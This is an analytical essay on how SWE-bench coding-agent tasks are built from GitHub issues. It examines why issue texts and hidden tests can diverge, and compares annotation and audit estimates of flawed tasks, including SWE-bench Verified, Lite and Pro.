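# Underspecified issue descriptions in coding-agent benchmarks as evidence on the limits of task specifications

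## How a software issue becomes a graded task, and where the text can fall short

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a software project's files, run commands and edit code. To compare coding agents, researchers give them tasks from real projects and grade the results automatically. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established this approach with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives a written description of a problem and a copy of the project's code, then returns a change to that code. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent has never seen.

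The arrangement assumes that the issue description and the code together determine what a correct change must do. When they don't, the agent may fail a test because it made a mistake, or only because it made a different choice from the original developer. Coding benchmarks have therefore become, somewhat by accident, a source of evidence on how fully a written task specifies the behaviour its author wants.

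### From issue to task

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, usually on GitHub, and organise work on it through issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report or feature request on the project's tracker. A pull request is a proposed code change, usually with tests, which maintainers discuss and then merge or reject. Contributors normally include a phrase such as "fixes #24" in a pull request that resolves an issue, so a script can match the two.

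Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 repositories. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that linked to an issue and that changed at least one test file, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests with and without the developer's change, and dropped candidates that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django. None of these steps required a person to read the issue and judge whether someone new to the project could work from it.

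A script then cut each pull request in two by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the reference fix, also known as the gold patch. The hidden tests fall into two groups:

- Evaluation tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. The dataset labels them FAIL_TO_PASS, and their job is to show that the problem has gone away.
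- Regression tests pass both before and after the reference fix and guard existing behaviour. Their label is PASS_TO_PASS.

An agent resolves a task only if its patch passes every test in both groups, so one unreasonable test is enough to make a task unfair. Tasks have a mean of 9.1 evaluation tests, but a few very large tasks raise the mean, and 60% of tasks have exactly one.

The agent's only written description of the task is the title and body of the linked issue, or of several issues joined together. This description averages 195 words, while the codebase averages 438,000 lines. Comments from before the pull request's first commit are stored in a separate field, which Jimenez and colleagues did not use in their experiments. The agent does not see any of the later review.

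Other groups have since reused this method widely. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successor benchmarks that cover Java and other languages, add visual material for interface bugs, or use longer tasks. Some successors also change the task text. SWE-bench Pro, for example, adds written requirements to the issue.

### Why issue and tests can come apart

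People usually file an issue to start a discussion, not to give a complete specification to someone who cannot ask questions. The reporter may not know whether they have found a bug, and a maintainer may reply that the behaviour is intended or suggest a different solution. Someone posts a draft change, reviewers debate names and messages, and contributors finalise the tests along with the code.

scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that supplies 229 of the tasks, requires two core developers to approve each pull request. The first item on its reviewer checklist is whether the change belongs in the library at all. Later items cover the naming of functions and parameters, backward compatibility, and whether a bug fix includes a test that would catch the bug if it returned. A reviewer can change the intended behaviour at any of these points, and nobody has to update the issue.

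The test author writes the tests after the decisions have been made. The tests are meant to confirm one specific fix, and the author had no particular reason to consider whether they would also accept a different one.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. If a hidden test calls a function that first appears in the reference fix, an agent would have to guess the function's name, which they thought might be impossible even for human developers. They therefore removed every task whose tests produced an `ImportError` or `AttributeError` when run against the old code. Python raises these errors when a name does not exist. The filter is sensible but narrow, because a test can also depend on the wording of a message, the type of an error, or the result for an input that the reporter never mentioned. Such a test fails on the old code without raising either error, so the filter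 does not remove the task.

### Two sets of fixes

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a task using *I* for the issue, *R* for the repository before the fix, *X\** for the reference fix and *T\** for the reference tests. To state the possible failures exactly, we also need two sets of patches.

*A* is the set of patches that a competent developer could reasonably write to resolve the issue, given *I* and *R* and nothing else.

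*P* is the set of patches that pass, meaning that every test in *T\** succeeds once the patch is in place.

Anyone can check whether a patch is in *P* by running the tests. Deciding whether it is in *A* takes judgement, and two careful people may disagree. The reference fix is always in *P*, because the pipeline kept a task only if the fix passed the tests. But the fix may not be in *A*, because the original developer knew things from the discussion that a reader of the issue does not.

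With these sets, three defects have simple definitions. If some patch is in *A* but not in *P*, the task has an overspecified test: a reasonable correct fix fails because it lacks a detail that the text leaves open. If some patch is in *P* but not in *A*, the task has a weak test, which lets an incorrect or incomplete fix through. Underspecified text concerns *A* alone. It is present when two members of *A* differ in behaviour that the requester cares about. (Members of *A* will nearly always differ in something, such as variable names or the file in which a helper function sits. Differences of that sort do no harm.)

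These defects can occur separately. If the text leaves a real choice open but the tests happen to accept either answer, no agent fails because of the gap, and the score doesn't reveal it. The tests can also require an internal detail of the reference fix when the text already states everything the requester wants, and good patches without that detail then fail. So a count of unfair tests is not a count of underspecified issues, and a high pass rate does not show that the issues were clear.

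OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example, from the algebra library sympy, of a task whose issue text and test match well. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the input and the error. The evaluation test calls `kernS` on that same input and checks that it returns the matching expression, so it is hard to think of a reasonable fix that would fail.

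### The text alone, and the text with the repository

The definition of *A* includes the repository, and leaving it out gives a different and usually much larger set. Two hundred words can rarely specify every detail of a change to a library, but developers also look at how neighbouring functions behave, how the project names things and how it withdraws features. The code settles many choices that the text seems to leave open.

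Jimenez and colleagues describe a case of this kind from the documentation generator Sphinx. A user complained that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function but rewrote it as though the setting were always on, so it failed a hidden test that covers the setting when off. Judged by the issue and the repository together, the model was wrong, because a sibling function that formats ordinary parameters checks the setting first, and the reference fix copied its logic. Someone who had only the issue might call the test unfair, since the user complained only about what happened with the setting on.

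The published estimates depend on the standard chosen. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in a human-screened subset of SWE-bench were invalid, and added that relying more on each repository's conventions could bring the figure closer to 5%. In one borderline task that they marked as erroneous, the issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, to get an upper bound. A more lenient judge could say that a developer who fixes hours but not minutes has read the issue too literally.

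A repository's conventions can show a developer how the project usually makes a given kind of change. They are less helpful for deciding whether to make the change, and they seldom determine the exact wording of a message.

### A worked case: scikit-learn-14520

A task from scikit-learn contains all of these difficulties. The library's `TfidfVectorizer` turns a collection of documents into a table of word weights. Its `transform` method accepted a `copy` parameter that was supposed to control whether the method works on a copy of the data or overwrites the original. A user noticed that the method ignored this parameter and always passed `copy=False` to an inner step. The user's issue consists of a title, two links to lines of code and a few short sentences, and ends with the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

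As OpenAI points out, a developer first has to work out whether this is a bug or intended behaviour. In a later release of the file, Debian's *text.py*, the inner step still accepts a `copy` value, so passing the user's choice along would be easy. Doing so would have almost no benefit, because the inner step receives a table that the method has just built from the raw text, and overwriting that table doesn't affect the user's data. A comment in the neighbouring `fit_transform` method gives much the same reason for the fixed value. A developer who understood all this could still choose to honour the parameter, document that it has no effect, or retire it.

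The pull request deprecated the `copy` parameter. Its test calls `transform` with `copy=True` and passes only if the call raises a `DeprecationWarning`, Python's standard notice that a feature is due to be removed, with a set message. The message begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a notice that backward compatibility will end in version 0.24. The table compares six possible fixes with this test's requirements.

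| Fix | Reasonable from the text alone? | Reasonable with the repository? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user's `copy` value to the inner step | Yes | Yes, though it gains almost nothing | No, there is no warning |
| Keep the behaviour and correct the documentation | Yes | Yes | No, there is no warning |
| Delete the parameter at once | Yes | No, the project retires features gradually | No, the test's own call now causes an error |
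| Raise a `DeprecationWarning` in the developer's own words | Yes | Yes | No, the message does not match |
| Raise a `FutureWarning` with the reference wording | Yes | Arguable | No, the category is wrong |
| Raise a `DeprecationWarning` with the reference wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The repository narrows the choice considerably. scikit-learn's contributor guide from about that time tells developers to use `DeprecationWarning` when deprecating a parameter, to name the versions in which it is deprecated and removed, and to leave two releases between them. For code under development as version 0.22, those versions are 0.22 and 0.24, the same numbers as in the test. A developer who had decided on deprecation could therefore work out the warning type and both version numbers without seeing the pull request.

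However, the guide's sample message for a parameter follows a different pattern from the required sentence, in which the old name "was renamed" in one version and "will be removed" in another. A developer who adapted the sample might write that `copy` "was deprecated in version 0.22 and will be removed in 0.24". That patch would do everything the project asks and still fail. Contributors settled on the required wording only after some discussion in the pull request, and OpenAI concludes that the task is nearly impossible for an agent that cannot see that discussion.

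scikit-learn itself adopted the choice shown in the `FutureWarning` row. According to its *Version 0.22* release notes, the project would use `FutureWarning` for deprecations from then on, because Python does not show a `DeprecationWarning` by default. Debian's copy of the file raises a `FutureWarning` with the exact sentence from the test. This released code would still fail the benchmark's test, which accepts only a `DeprecationWarning`, because the source code of pytest, the testing tool involved, treats the two warnings as separate categories.

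The task's text is underspecified because it leaves open whether to honour `copy` or retire it, and the person who reported the problem would notice the difference. The test is also overspecified, since it checks the phrasing of a warning, which the reporter probably did not care about. It is a little weak too, because it only tries a call that uses `copy`. A patch that issued the warning on every call would pass, although scikit-learn's guide asks for a test that no warning appears in other cases. One of the regression tests might catch such a patch. The filter for invented names could not have helped, since `copy` already existed.

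OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a problem, so it does not show how common such tasks are among the 2,294 in SWE-bench. A round of human screening did not settle the question. The SWE-bench site describes the 500 tasks that passed the screening, now SWE-bench Verified, as "solvable given the available information", but Epoch AI now labels the same benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

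A task is sound if all members of *A* agree on the behaviour the requester cares about and all of them lie in *P*. Weak tests are a separate worry, since they concern patches outside *A*. Annotators, auditors and experimenters have tried to estimate, by quite different methods, the share of tasks for which every reasonable reading leads to the same accepted behaviour.

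## The human annotation behind SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers with Python experience to check SWE-bench tasks by hand. OpenAI was using the benchmark to track how well its models could do software work on their own, and it suspected that impossible tasks made the models look weaker than they were. It was willing to discard good tasks to get a set it could trust. The published percentages are easy to misread because the goal was to build a clean benchmark, not to measure how common bad tasks are.

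### How the annotators worked

OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test prospective annotators, who had to pass to take part. Each of the 1,699 tasks then went to three annotators, who labelled it separately, for a total of 5,097 completed forms, or about 55 per annotator.

Annotators worked through each task in the order set by OpenAI's form, the *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. They first opened the pull request and got to know the relevant code. They then read the issue and imagined an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask anyone for clarification. They were not to follow links or read the discussion below the issue, since an agent would have neither. After rating the issue text, they studied the reference fix and the tests, and rated whether the tests would accept every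 reasonable solution. They gave each rating on a scale from 0 to 3 and explained it in writing.

| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "well-specified", and clear about what a successful solution requires | "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but a sensible interpretation exists | They accept most correct solutions but may miss "some unusual solutions" |
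| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity", so it is unclear what success would look like | They work, but may miss "some perfectly reasonable solutions" |
| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" without more information | They are "too narrow/broad", or look for something other than what the issue is about |

The form named an example for every level, and scikit-learn-14520 served as the example of both level 2 text and level 3 tests.

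OpenAI combined the three annotators' labels by taking the most severe one for the text and the most severe one for the tests, and removed the task if either was 2 or above. It also removed tasks for which an annotator reported another major problem. A single annotator could therefore eliminate a task that the other two thought was fine.

The `kernS` task from sympy, whose test repeats the reporter's failing input, passed the annotation screening easily. In the notes OpenAI published, the annotator scored both the issue text and the tests 0 and wrote that the tests would "cover all possible solutions", which is true in the sense that a correct fix should pass. A patch that handled only this one input might also pass, but the form has no separate question about weak tests, so an annotator who noticed one could report it only under "other major issues".

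The instructions for the two ratings also differed on the codebase. For the text, annotators could count anything the imagined engineer might learn from the repository. For the tests, OpenAI told them that the setup works only if the tests rely on no detail that is "not present in the issue description". Taken literally, this makes a test unfair if it checks for a warning type that the project's contributor guide prescribes but the issue doesn't mention. But the same page also includes the word "reasonable" to describe solutions, and a reasonable developer reads the contributor guide, so annotators could have judged such a test fair or unfair. Those who followed the literal wording will have flagged more tests than they would have under the standard they used for the text.

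### The results and their overlap

At least one annotator rated the issue description 2 or 3 for 38.3% of the tasks, and at least one rated the tests 2 or 3 for 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, leaving about 540.

These three percentages also limit how far the two flags can overlap. Together the flags add up to 99.4%, but no more than 68.3% of tasks can carry either one, so at least 31.1% must carry both. The overlap also can't exceed 38.3%, since that is every task with flagged text. Subtracting the overlap from each total gives two ranges:

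- Between 22.8% and 30.0% of tasks had acceptable text but unfair tests.
- At most 7.2% of tasks had underspecified text but acceptable tests.

So at least four in five of the tasks with flagged issue descriptions also had flagged tests. This overlap is expected because test authors write tests to confirm the fix they already have, and such tests rarely accept a fix that makes different choices.

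Tasks with acceptable issue text but unfair tests make up between 37% and 49% of all tasks with flagged tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of annotation, describes a Django task that probably belongs in this group. The issue is a request to deprecate the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. The request is clear, but the test also checks the exact wording of the deprecation warning, which the issue doesn't give and few engineers would ask the requester about. Annotators judged the test inadequate.

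For this reason, the 61.1% figure is weak evidence of how often people leave out something they care about. The 38.3% figure is more relevant, but it depends heavily on the decision to count the most severe of three labels.

### One flag out of three

Suppose, for illustration, that annotators flag tasks independently and that each flags a share *p* of them. The chance that at least one of three flags a given task is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. This chance reaches 38.3% when *p* is only about 15%, and 61.1% when *p* is only about 27%.

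Real annotators aren't independent, because some tasks are plainly worse than others and everyone notices. The released labels show by how much. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces a dataset called SWE-TQ, made from these labels in order to test automated judges. Its authors reduced each rating to a yes or no (2 and 3 count as flawed) and kept only the tasks on which all three annotators agreed. Two of them then reviewed the remaining tasks by hand and removed those with either of two recurring errors, along with any on which they couldn't agree:

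- Annotators had accepted the text although key information was available only through an external link.
- Annotators had accepted the tests although they required an exact error message that the issue didn't give.

This left 1,076 Python tasks for the clarity of the text and 833 for the tests. (The paper calls the second label "test coverage", which is a little misleading, since OpenAI asked whether tests reject good patches and not whether they catch bad ones.)

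Each set is split into a part that the automated judge learns from and a part held back to test it. In the set on tests, the held-back part is the most recent 20% of tasks, because a project's tests change along with its code. In the set on clarity, it is a random 30%, because a split by date would have left only ten underspecified tasks to test the judge on. The figures below combine both parts, since the split doesn't matter for counting.

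The cleaning matters because it removed 34 tasks from the clarity set and 148 from the set covering the tests. The two error rules apply only to tasks that annotators had accepted. If all 34 are added back as accepted, all three annotators accepted the text of 1,049 tasks, which leaves 38.3% with at least one flag, the figure OpenAI reported. The same calculation for the tests comes within 0.1 percentage points of OpenAI's figure.

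With the removed tasks restored, all three annotators agreed on whether to flag the text of 1,110 tasks and the tests of 981. All three flagged the text of only 61 tasks (3.6%) and the tests of 321 (18.9%). If their flags had been statistically independent, all three would have flagged the text of about 6 tasks and the tests of about 33, so the annotators were clearly responding to something in the tasks. But of the 650 tasks whose text at least one annotator flagged, 589 had text that at least one other annotator thought was good enough.

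A majority vote would fall somewhere between these extremes, and a statistic in *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate where. *SPICE* reports Krippendorff's alpha for OpenAI's labels. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The paper gives an alpha of 0.41 for the tests, but its figure for the issue text is 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another.

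The estimate for the text starts from the 589 split tasks, in each of which two of the three pairs of annotators disagree. Across all 1,699 tasks, 23.1% of pairs therefore disagree. An alpha of 0.24 means that this is 76% of the disagreement expected by chance, so chance disagreement is 30.4%. With yes-or-no labels, chance disagreement is approximately 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* here is the share of all ratings that are flags. Solving for *p* gives 18.7%, or about 953 flags. Only one combination of single, double and triple flags fits both this total and the known counts, and it has about 181 tasks with exactly two flags. Adding the 61 tasks that all three annotators flagged gives a majority on about 14% of tasks. An alpha of 0.21 gives about 12%.

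| Who must flag the task | Underspecified text | Tests that may reject valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator of three (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| At least two of three (estimated from alpha) | 12% to 14% | 35% to 41% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The same labels thus support either a claim that more than a third of the issues are underspecified or a claim that fewer than 4% are. The figures for the tests vary less. By the same estimates, if one annotator flagged a task's tests, a second annotator picked at random would also flag them about 64% of the time. For the issue text, the figure is between 35% and 38%. Annotators could compare a test with the issue line by line and point to a missing name or message, but they had no similar way to settle whether an interpretation was "sensible".

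OpenAI defends its rule for combining labels by arguing that annotators can easily miss a problem. This is a good argument when the problem is concrete, such as a required sentence that appears nowhere in the issue, because one annotator who finds it should outweigh two who overlooked it. The argument is weaker when the problem is vagueness. If two developers can see what an issue asks for and a third can't, the third may have noticed a real ambiguity or may know the project less well. OpenAI asked annotators how confident they were, but its rule gives no extra weight to confident answers.

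Nobody seems to have settled these disagreements case by case. Oliva and colleagues write that OpenAI used a moderator, but OpenAI's account describes only a rule of taking the most severe label. The rule also affects later work that treats the combined label as ground truth. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' judgments with that label and found that when the models flagged an issue, they usually agreed with the label, but they missed most of the issues it marks as underspecified.

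A later project used the same guidelines but a different way of combining opinions. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven languages other than Python, two annotators labelled each task and then reviewed each other's work until they had one agreed label. The project kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, so it removed about a third where OpenAI had removed two thirds. The projects and languages differ, and the rule for combining labels can't explain the whole gap. But the SWE-TQ counts allow one closer comparison. Both annotators flagged the text of 3.5% of these tasks and the tests of 18.6%, very near the unanimous rates for Python. (Two people agree more easily than three, so this doesn't mean the tasks were equally good.)

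### What the filter did to the benchmark

From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that annotators expected to take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. It tested its GPT-4o model with several publicly available scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through a task. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

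OpenAI took the rise as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark underestimates agents. The new set also has a smaller share of hard tasks, which could also explain the rise. Annotators estimated that 9% of the final 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 22.2% of the original sample. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty, averaged over all the scaffolds. If the easier mix of tasks were the only cause, the scores within each band would have stayed the same, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain the most tasks.

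This check is useful but inconclusive, because the filter removed a much larger share of the difficult tasks. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 such tasks appear in the final set. If those are nearly all the long tasks that passed the filter, as OpenAI's selection rule implies, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. The SWE-TQ averages also link underspecification to larger changes. Where all three annotators called the text underspecified, the reference fix changes 74 lines on average, compared with 26 where all three accepted it. For the tests, the averages are 78 and 14. A larger change involves more decisions, yet the issues that all three found underspecified are shorter, at 156 words on average compared with 202.

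A band such as "15 minutes to an hour" covers a wide range of tasks, and the filter may have removed the harder ones within it. This could explain some of the rise inside each band.

The scores also give a rough idea of how many solvable tasks OpenAI removed. If GPT-4o resolved 16% of all tasks and 33.2% of the 31.7% that passed the filter, it must have resolved about 8% of those that failed. If every removed task had been impossible, it would have scored about 50% on the rest. These figures are approximate because the 500 tasks are not a random sample of those that passed, and OpenAI ran each scaffold only once. Resolving a task also doesn't prove that it was fair, because an agent can guess a missing detail or have seen it in training. But the result fits OpenAI's description of the filter as probably "overzealous". The filter also didn't catch every flawed task, since Brand and Denain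 estimate that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks are invalid.

### A smaller inspection with a lower count

At about the same time, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, classified the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks that the benchmark's makers had selected from it. They sorted each task by hand, using the issue and the reference fix, and found that 10.0% of the issues did not contain enough information. Some of these tasks required a specific function name or error message that the issue never gave. Others allowed several interpretations, only some of which would pass the tests. For instance, an issue might suggest two solutions when the tests accept only the one the developers later chose.

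A further 5.0% of the issues proposed a solution that differed from the actual fix, so an agent could fail by following the reporter's advice. This problem is distinct from missing information and easy to overlook, because such an issue can seem very well specified. The exact fix appeared in 4.3% of the issues. Xia and colleagues removed all three groups, which left 249 tasks. The leading agents' scores changed little. The best agent had resolved 15 of the 51 removed tasks, and its score rose from 43.0% to 45.8%.

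The 10.0% is well below OpenAI's 38.3%, even though Xia and colleagues counted unstated names and messages, which OpenAI's form covered mainly in its question about tests. Two differences explain at least part of the gap. The filter for SWE-bench Lite was meant to remove tasks with unstated names and messages, although Xia and colleagues found that some remained. They also assigned each task to one category, whereas OpenAI used the harshest of three annotators' labels. Their figure is much closer to the 12% to 14% estimated for a majority of OpenAI's annotators. The two samples differ too much to confirm it, but this suggests that much of the gap comes from how OpenAI combined its labels.

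### Judging an unfamiliar codebase

OpenAI's annotators were not necessarily experts in the projects they judged, though they had time to become familiar with each one. An outsider can still answer some questions reliably, such as whether an issue includes an example that reproduces the bug, whether it suggests two incompatible solutions, and whether a test requires a sentence that appears nowhere in the issue.

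Other questions depend on knowing the project. An outsider may not know whether the reported behaviour is intentional, whether a convention settles what the issue leaves open, or whether the maintainers would have accepted a different fix. An annotator without this knowledge may flag a gap that any regular contributor would fill without thinking, or accept an underspecified description because the only solution they thought of happens to match the reference fix.

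Oliva and colleagues ran into this when they applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from another dataset, SWE-Gym. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers, who spent a week calibrating and then met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Two people labelled each task. Weekly alpha still ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the text and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests, all well below the 0.67 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum. Agreement on the tests was unusually high in the first week, when many of the tasks came from pydantic, which the group had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the week they reached SQLGlot, which none of them knew well. Oliva and colleagues were arguing for an automated tool, so they had some reason to stress the problems with manual work. But OpenAI's much larger group agreed no better about the text, and its alpha of 0.41 for the tests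 was barely higher than the researchers' best weekly score.

Even the SWE-TQ corrections depend on this kind of knowledge. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives a Django task as an example of tests that annotators wrongly accepted. Error messages for subcommands had lost their usual formatting, and the test requires an exact message, ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'", that the issue doesn't include. But Python's standard `argparse` module generates that wording, so a developer who restored the usual formatting would get the right message without having seen it. The three annotators who accepted the test were arguably right. In the paper's example of wrongly accepted text, from the plotting library matplotlib, the code appears only in a linked image. OpenAI had told annotators to assume that images embedded in an issue would be visible, so they may have been following instructions.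 The 34 and 148 removed tasks are better seen as disputed than as proven mistakes.

Another limitation would remain even if annotators knew the codebase better. They opened the pull request before rating the issue text, so they could already have known how the developer fixed the problem. Knowing the fix tends to make an issue look clearer, but it could also have alerted some annotators to a choice they would otherwise have missed, so it is unclear which way the ratings were skewed overall, if at all.

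The form also did not ask annotators to describe the behaviour they would have implemented. So two annotators could both call an issue clear while imagining different fixes, and their labels would count as agreement.

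## Expert audits of the tasks that models fail

By early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. All 500 tasks had passed its 2024 annotation, so the answer would also show how much that screening had missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a new review by software engineers.

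### What the engineers found in 138 tasks

OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The post gives no cut-off for consistency, so o3 may have solved some of them in many of its runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and whenever one of them reported a fault, another team checked it.

OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them, had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for any person or model. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

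- 49 tasks (35.5%) had narrow tests, which enforce specific implementation details and so reject many working patches.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had wide tests, which check functionality that the description never asked for.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

The post's opening summary describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct patches, but the breakdown supports this only for the 75 with narrow or wide tests, which are 54.3% of the audited tasks.

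The total depends heavily on the further team's check of the reviewers' flags. If six reviewers worked independently and each flagged 14% of tasks, at least one of them would flag about 60% of tasks, so a total that included every flagged task would be weak evidence of how many are flawed. Requiring confirmation makes this audit more careful than the 2024 annotation, in which one harsh rating was enough to remove a task. But OpenAI doesn't say how many flags the further team rejected, or how often the original reviewers agreed.

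### A missing name and two missing issues

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. The Python code checker pylint comes with a tool called pyreverse, which draws class diagrams from source code. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the annotations that state the type of value a variable holds. The issue includes a short class whose parameter `a` has the hint `str` and the default value `None`, and it asks for "something like : `a : String`" in the diagram.

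The pull request added a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. The test file imports this function at the top, so a patch that puts the same logic under any other name causes an `ImportError` before any test in the file runs. OpenAI grants that some models might think to create such a function, but a correct solution doesn't need one with that name.

Jimenez and colleagues' filter for import errors should have removed this task, and OpenAI does not explain why it did not. In 2024 all three annotators accepted the task's tests, which supports OpenAI's earlier argument that annotators easily overlook concrete faults.

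The issue's phrase "something like" also leaves open whether the diagram should show `String` or Python's own name for the type, `str`, a difference the user would notice. The import error hides this gap because most patches fail before any test in that file can compare the labels.

The example of wide tests is sympy-18199. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, *x* = 0 is always a solution, but according to the issue the function leaves it out, for example in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. A developer could fix the reported problem by adding 0 to the results whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*.

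But the pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work for composite moduli (non-prime values of *p*). The tests cover all of this, while the task description contains only the issue about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Studying the repository would hardly have helped, since a report of a missing root gives a developer no reason to extend the function to composite moduli.

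The pull request names all three issues, but SWE-bench used only one of them, so the agent never received the requests in the other two. The people who wrote the issues did not cause this gap. The task's text clearly fails to determine the tested behaviour, but this is little evidence of how much people leave out when they describe what they want. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 26 wide-test tasks arose in the same way.

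### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's rate

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That would be 297 of the 500 tasks, more than twice as many as OpenAI examined. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

Unfair tests cause failures, so tasks with unfair tests will make up an unusually high share of a sample of failed tasks. That share is higher for stronger models, because they fail fewer sound tasks. At the top score of 80.9%, about 96 tasks remained unsolved. If those had included all 82 flawed tasks, the same audit would have found flaws in about 86% of the unsolved tasks, without any change to the benchmark.

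The 16.4% figure counts the other 362 tasks as sound, and it is a minimum for the whole benchmark only if the engineers' verdicts are correct. If *r* is the flawed share among those 362, the overall share is (82 + 362*r*)/500, which is 20.0% when *r* is 5% and 23.6% when *r* is 10%. *r* is probably above zero, because agents can pass unfair tests by guessing the missing detail or remembering the fix. A sample of failures is also unlikely to include weak tests, and none of the named categories in the February audit covers them.

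Mistaken verdicts would lower the minimum, to 13.1% if a fifth of the 82 were wrong. The engineers reviewed only tasks that had given o3 trouble, and OpenAI reports no comparison group of tasks that o3 solved reliably. Including some of those, without telling the engineers which they were, would have shown how often they call an apparently sound task flawed and given a direct estimate of *r*.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

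Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had also started from failed tasks in their review for the research group Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand for unclear descriptions or overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. In one case the issue suggested a `FutureWarning` that the pull request did not use. In another, a Django ticket referred to a test patch that the agent could not see.

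Brand and Denain projected this 35% to get their range of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. Applying it to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. They then included tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved, which raised the total to 10%, or 50 tasks. Since 50 is 35% of 143, their upper estimate must cover roughly 140 hard tasks, about as many as the 138 in OpenAI's audit.

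The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how often the reviewers found fault. OpenAI's engineers found fault in 59% of cases, and Brand and Denain in 35%. Chance could explain part of the gap, since Brand and Denain's 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about half. But that result would be very unlikely if the true rate were 59%. A difference in strictness is not an obvious explanation, because Brand and Denain describe their own standard as very strict. The number of reviewers may matter more, since six engineers have more chances than one or two to notice a line that imports a function not mentioned in the issue.

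Epoch AI's current SWE-bench Verified page repeats the range of 5% to 10% and gives no new rate for its "Flawed" label. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for instance when a test needs network access. At least one earlier run on the benchmark's leaderboard solved 11 of them, so the issue text didn't cause these failures.

### SWE-bench Pro adds what the issue leaves out

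In the February post, OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, arguing that models had memorised less of it. The post describes no audit of Pro's tests, but Pro's design directly addresses both narrow and wide tests.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects for the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Instead of starting from issues, they looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) in which the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature and makes new tests pass. Such a change may have no usable issue, so people write the task text, drawing on commit messages, pull requests and any discussion. It has up to three parts:

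- A problem statement describes the bug or feature in the style of an issue.
- A list of requirements gives further details of the expected behaviour, based on what the tests check. For example, it might name the routes that a web service must offer.
- An interface note gives the names of classes and functions that the tests expect, where this matters.

An interface note would have included an instruction to create `get_annotation`, and a list of requirements would have mentioned composite moduli. The added text is meant to shrink *A*, the set of reasonable patches, until it lies inside *P*, the set of patches that pass. Deng and colleagues also had annotators remove tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the description. According to the ICML conference page for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer confirmed that each problem was solvable. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page contrasts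 this approach with discarding underspecified issues, as OpenAI had done to create Verified.

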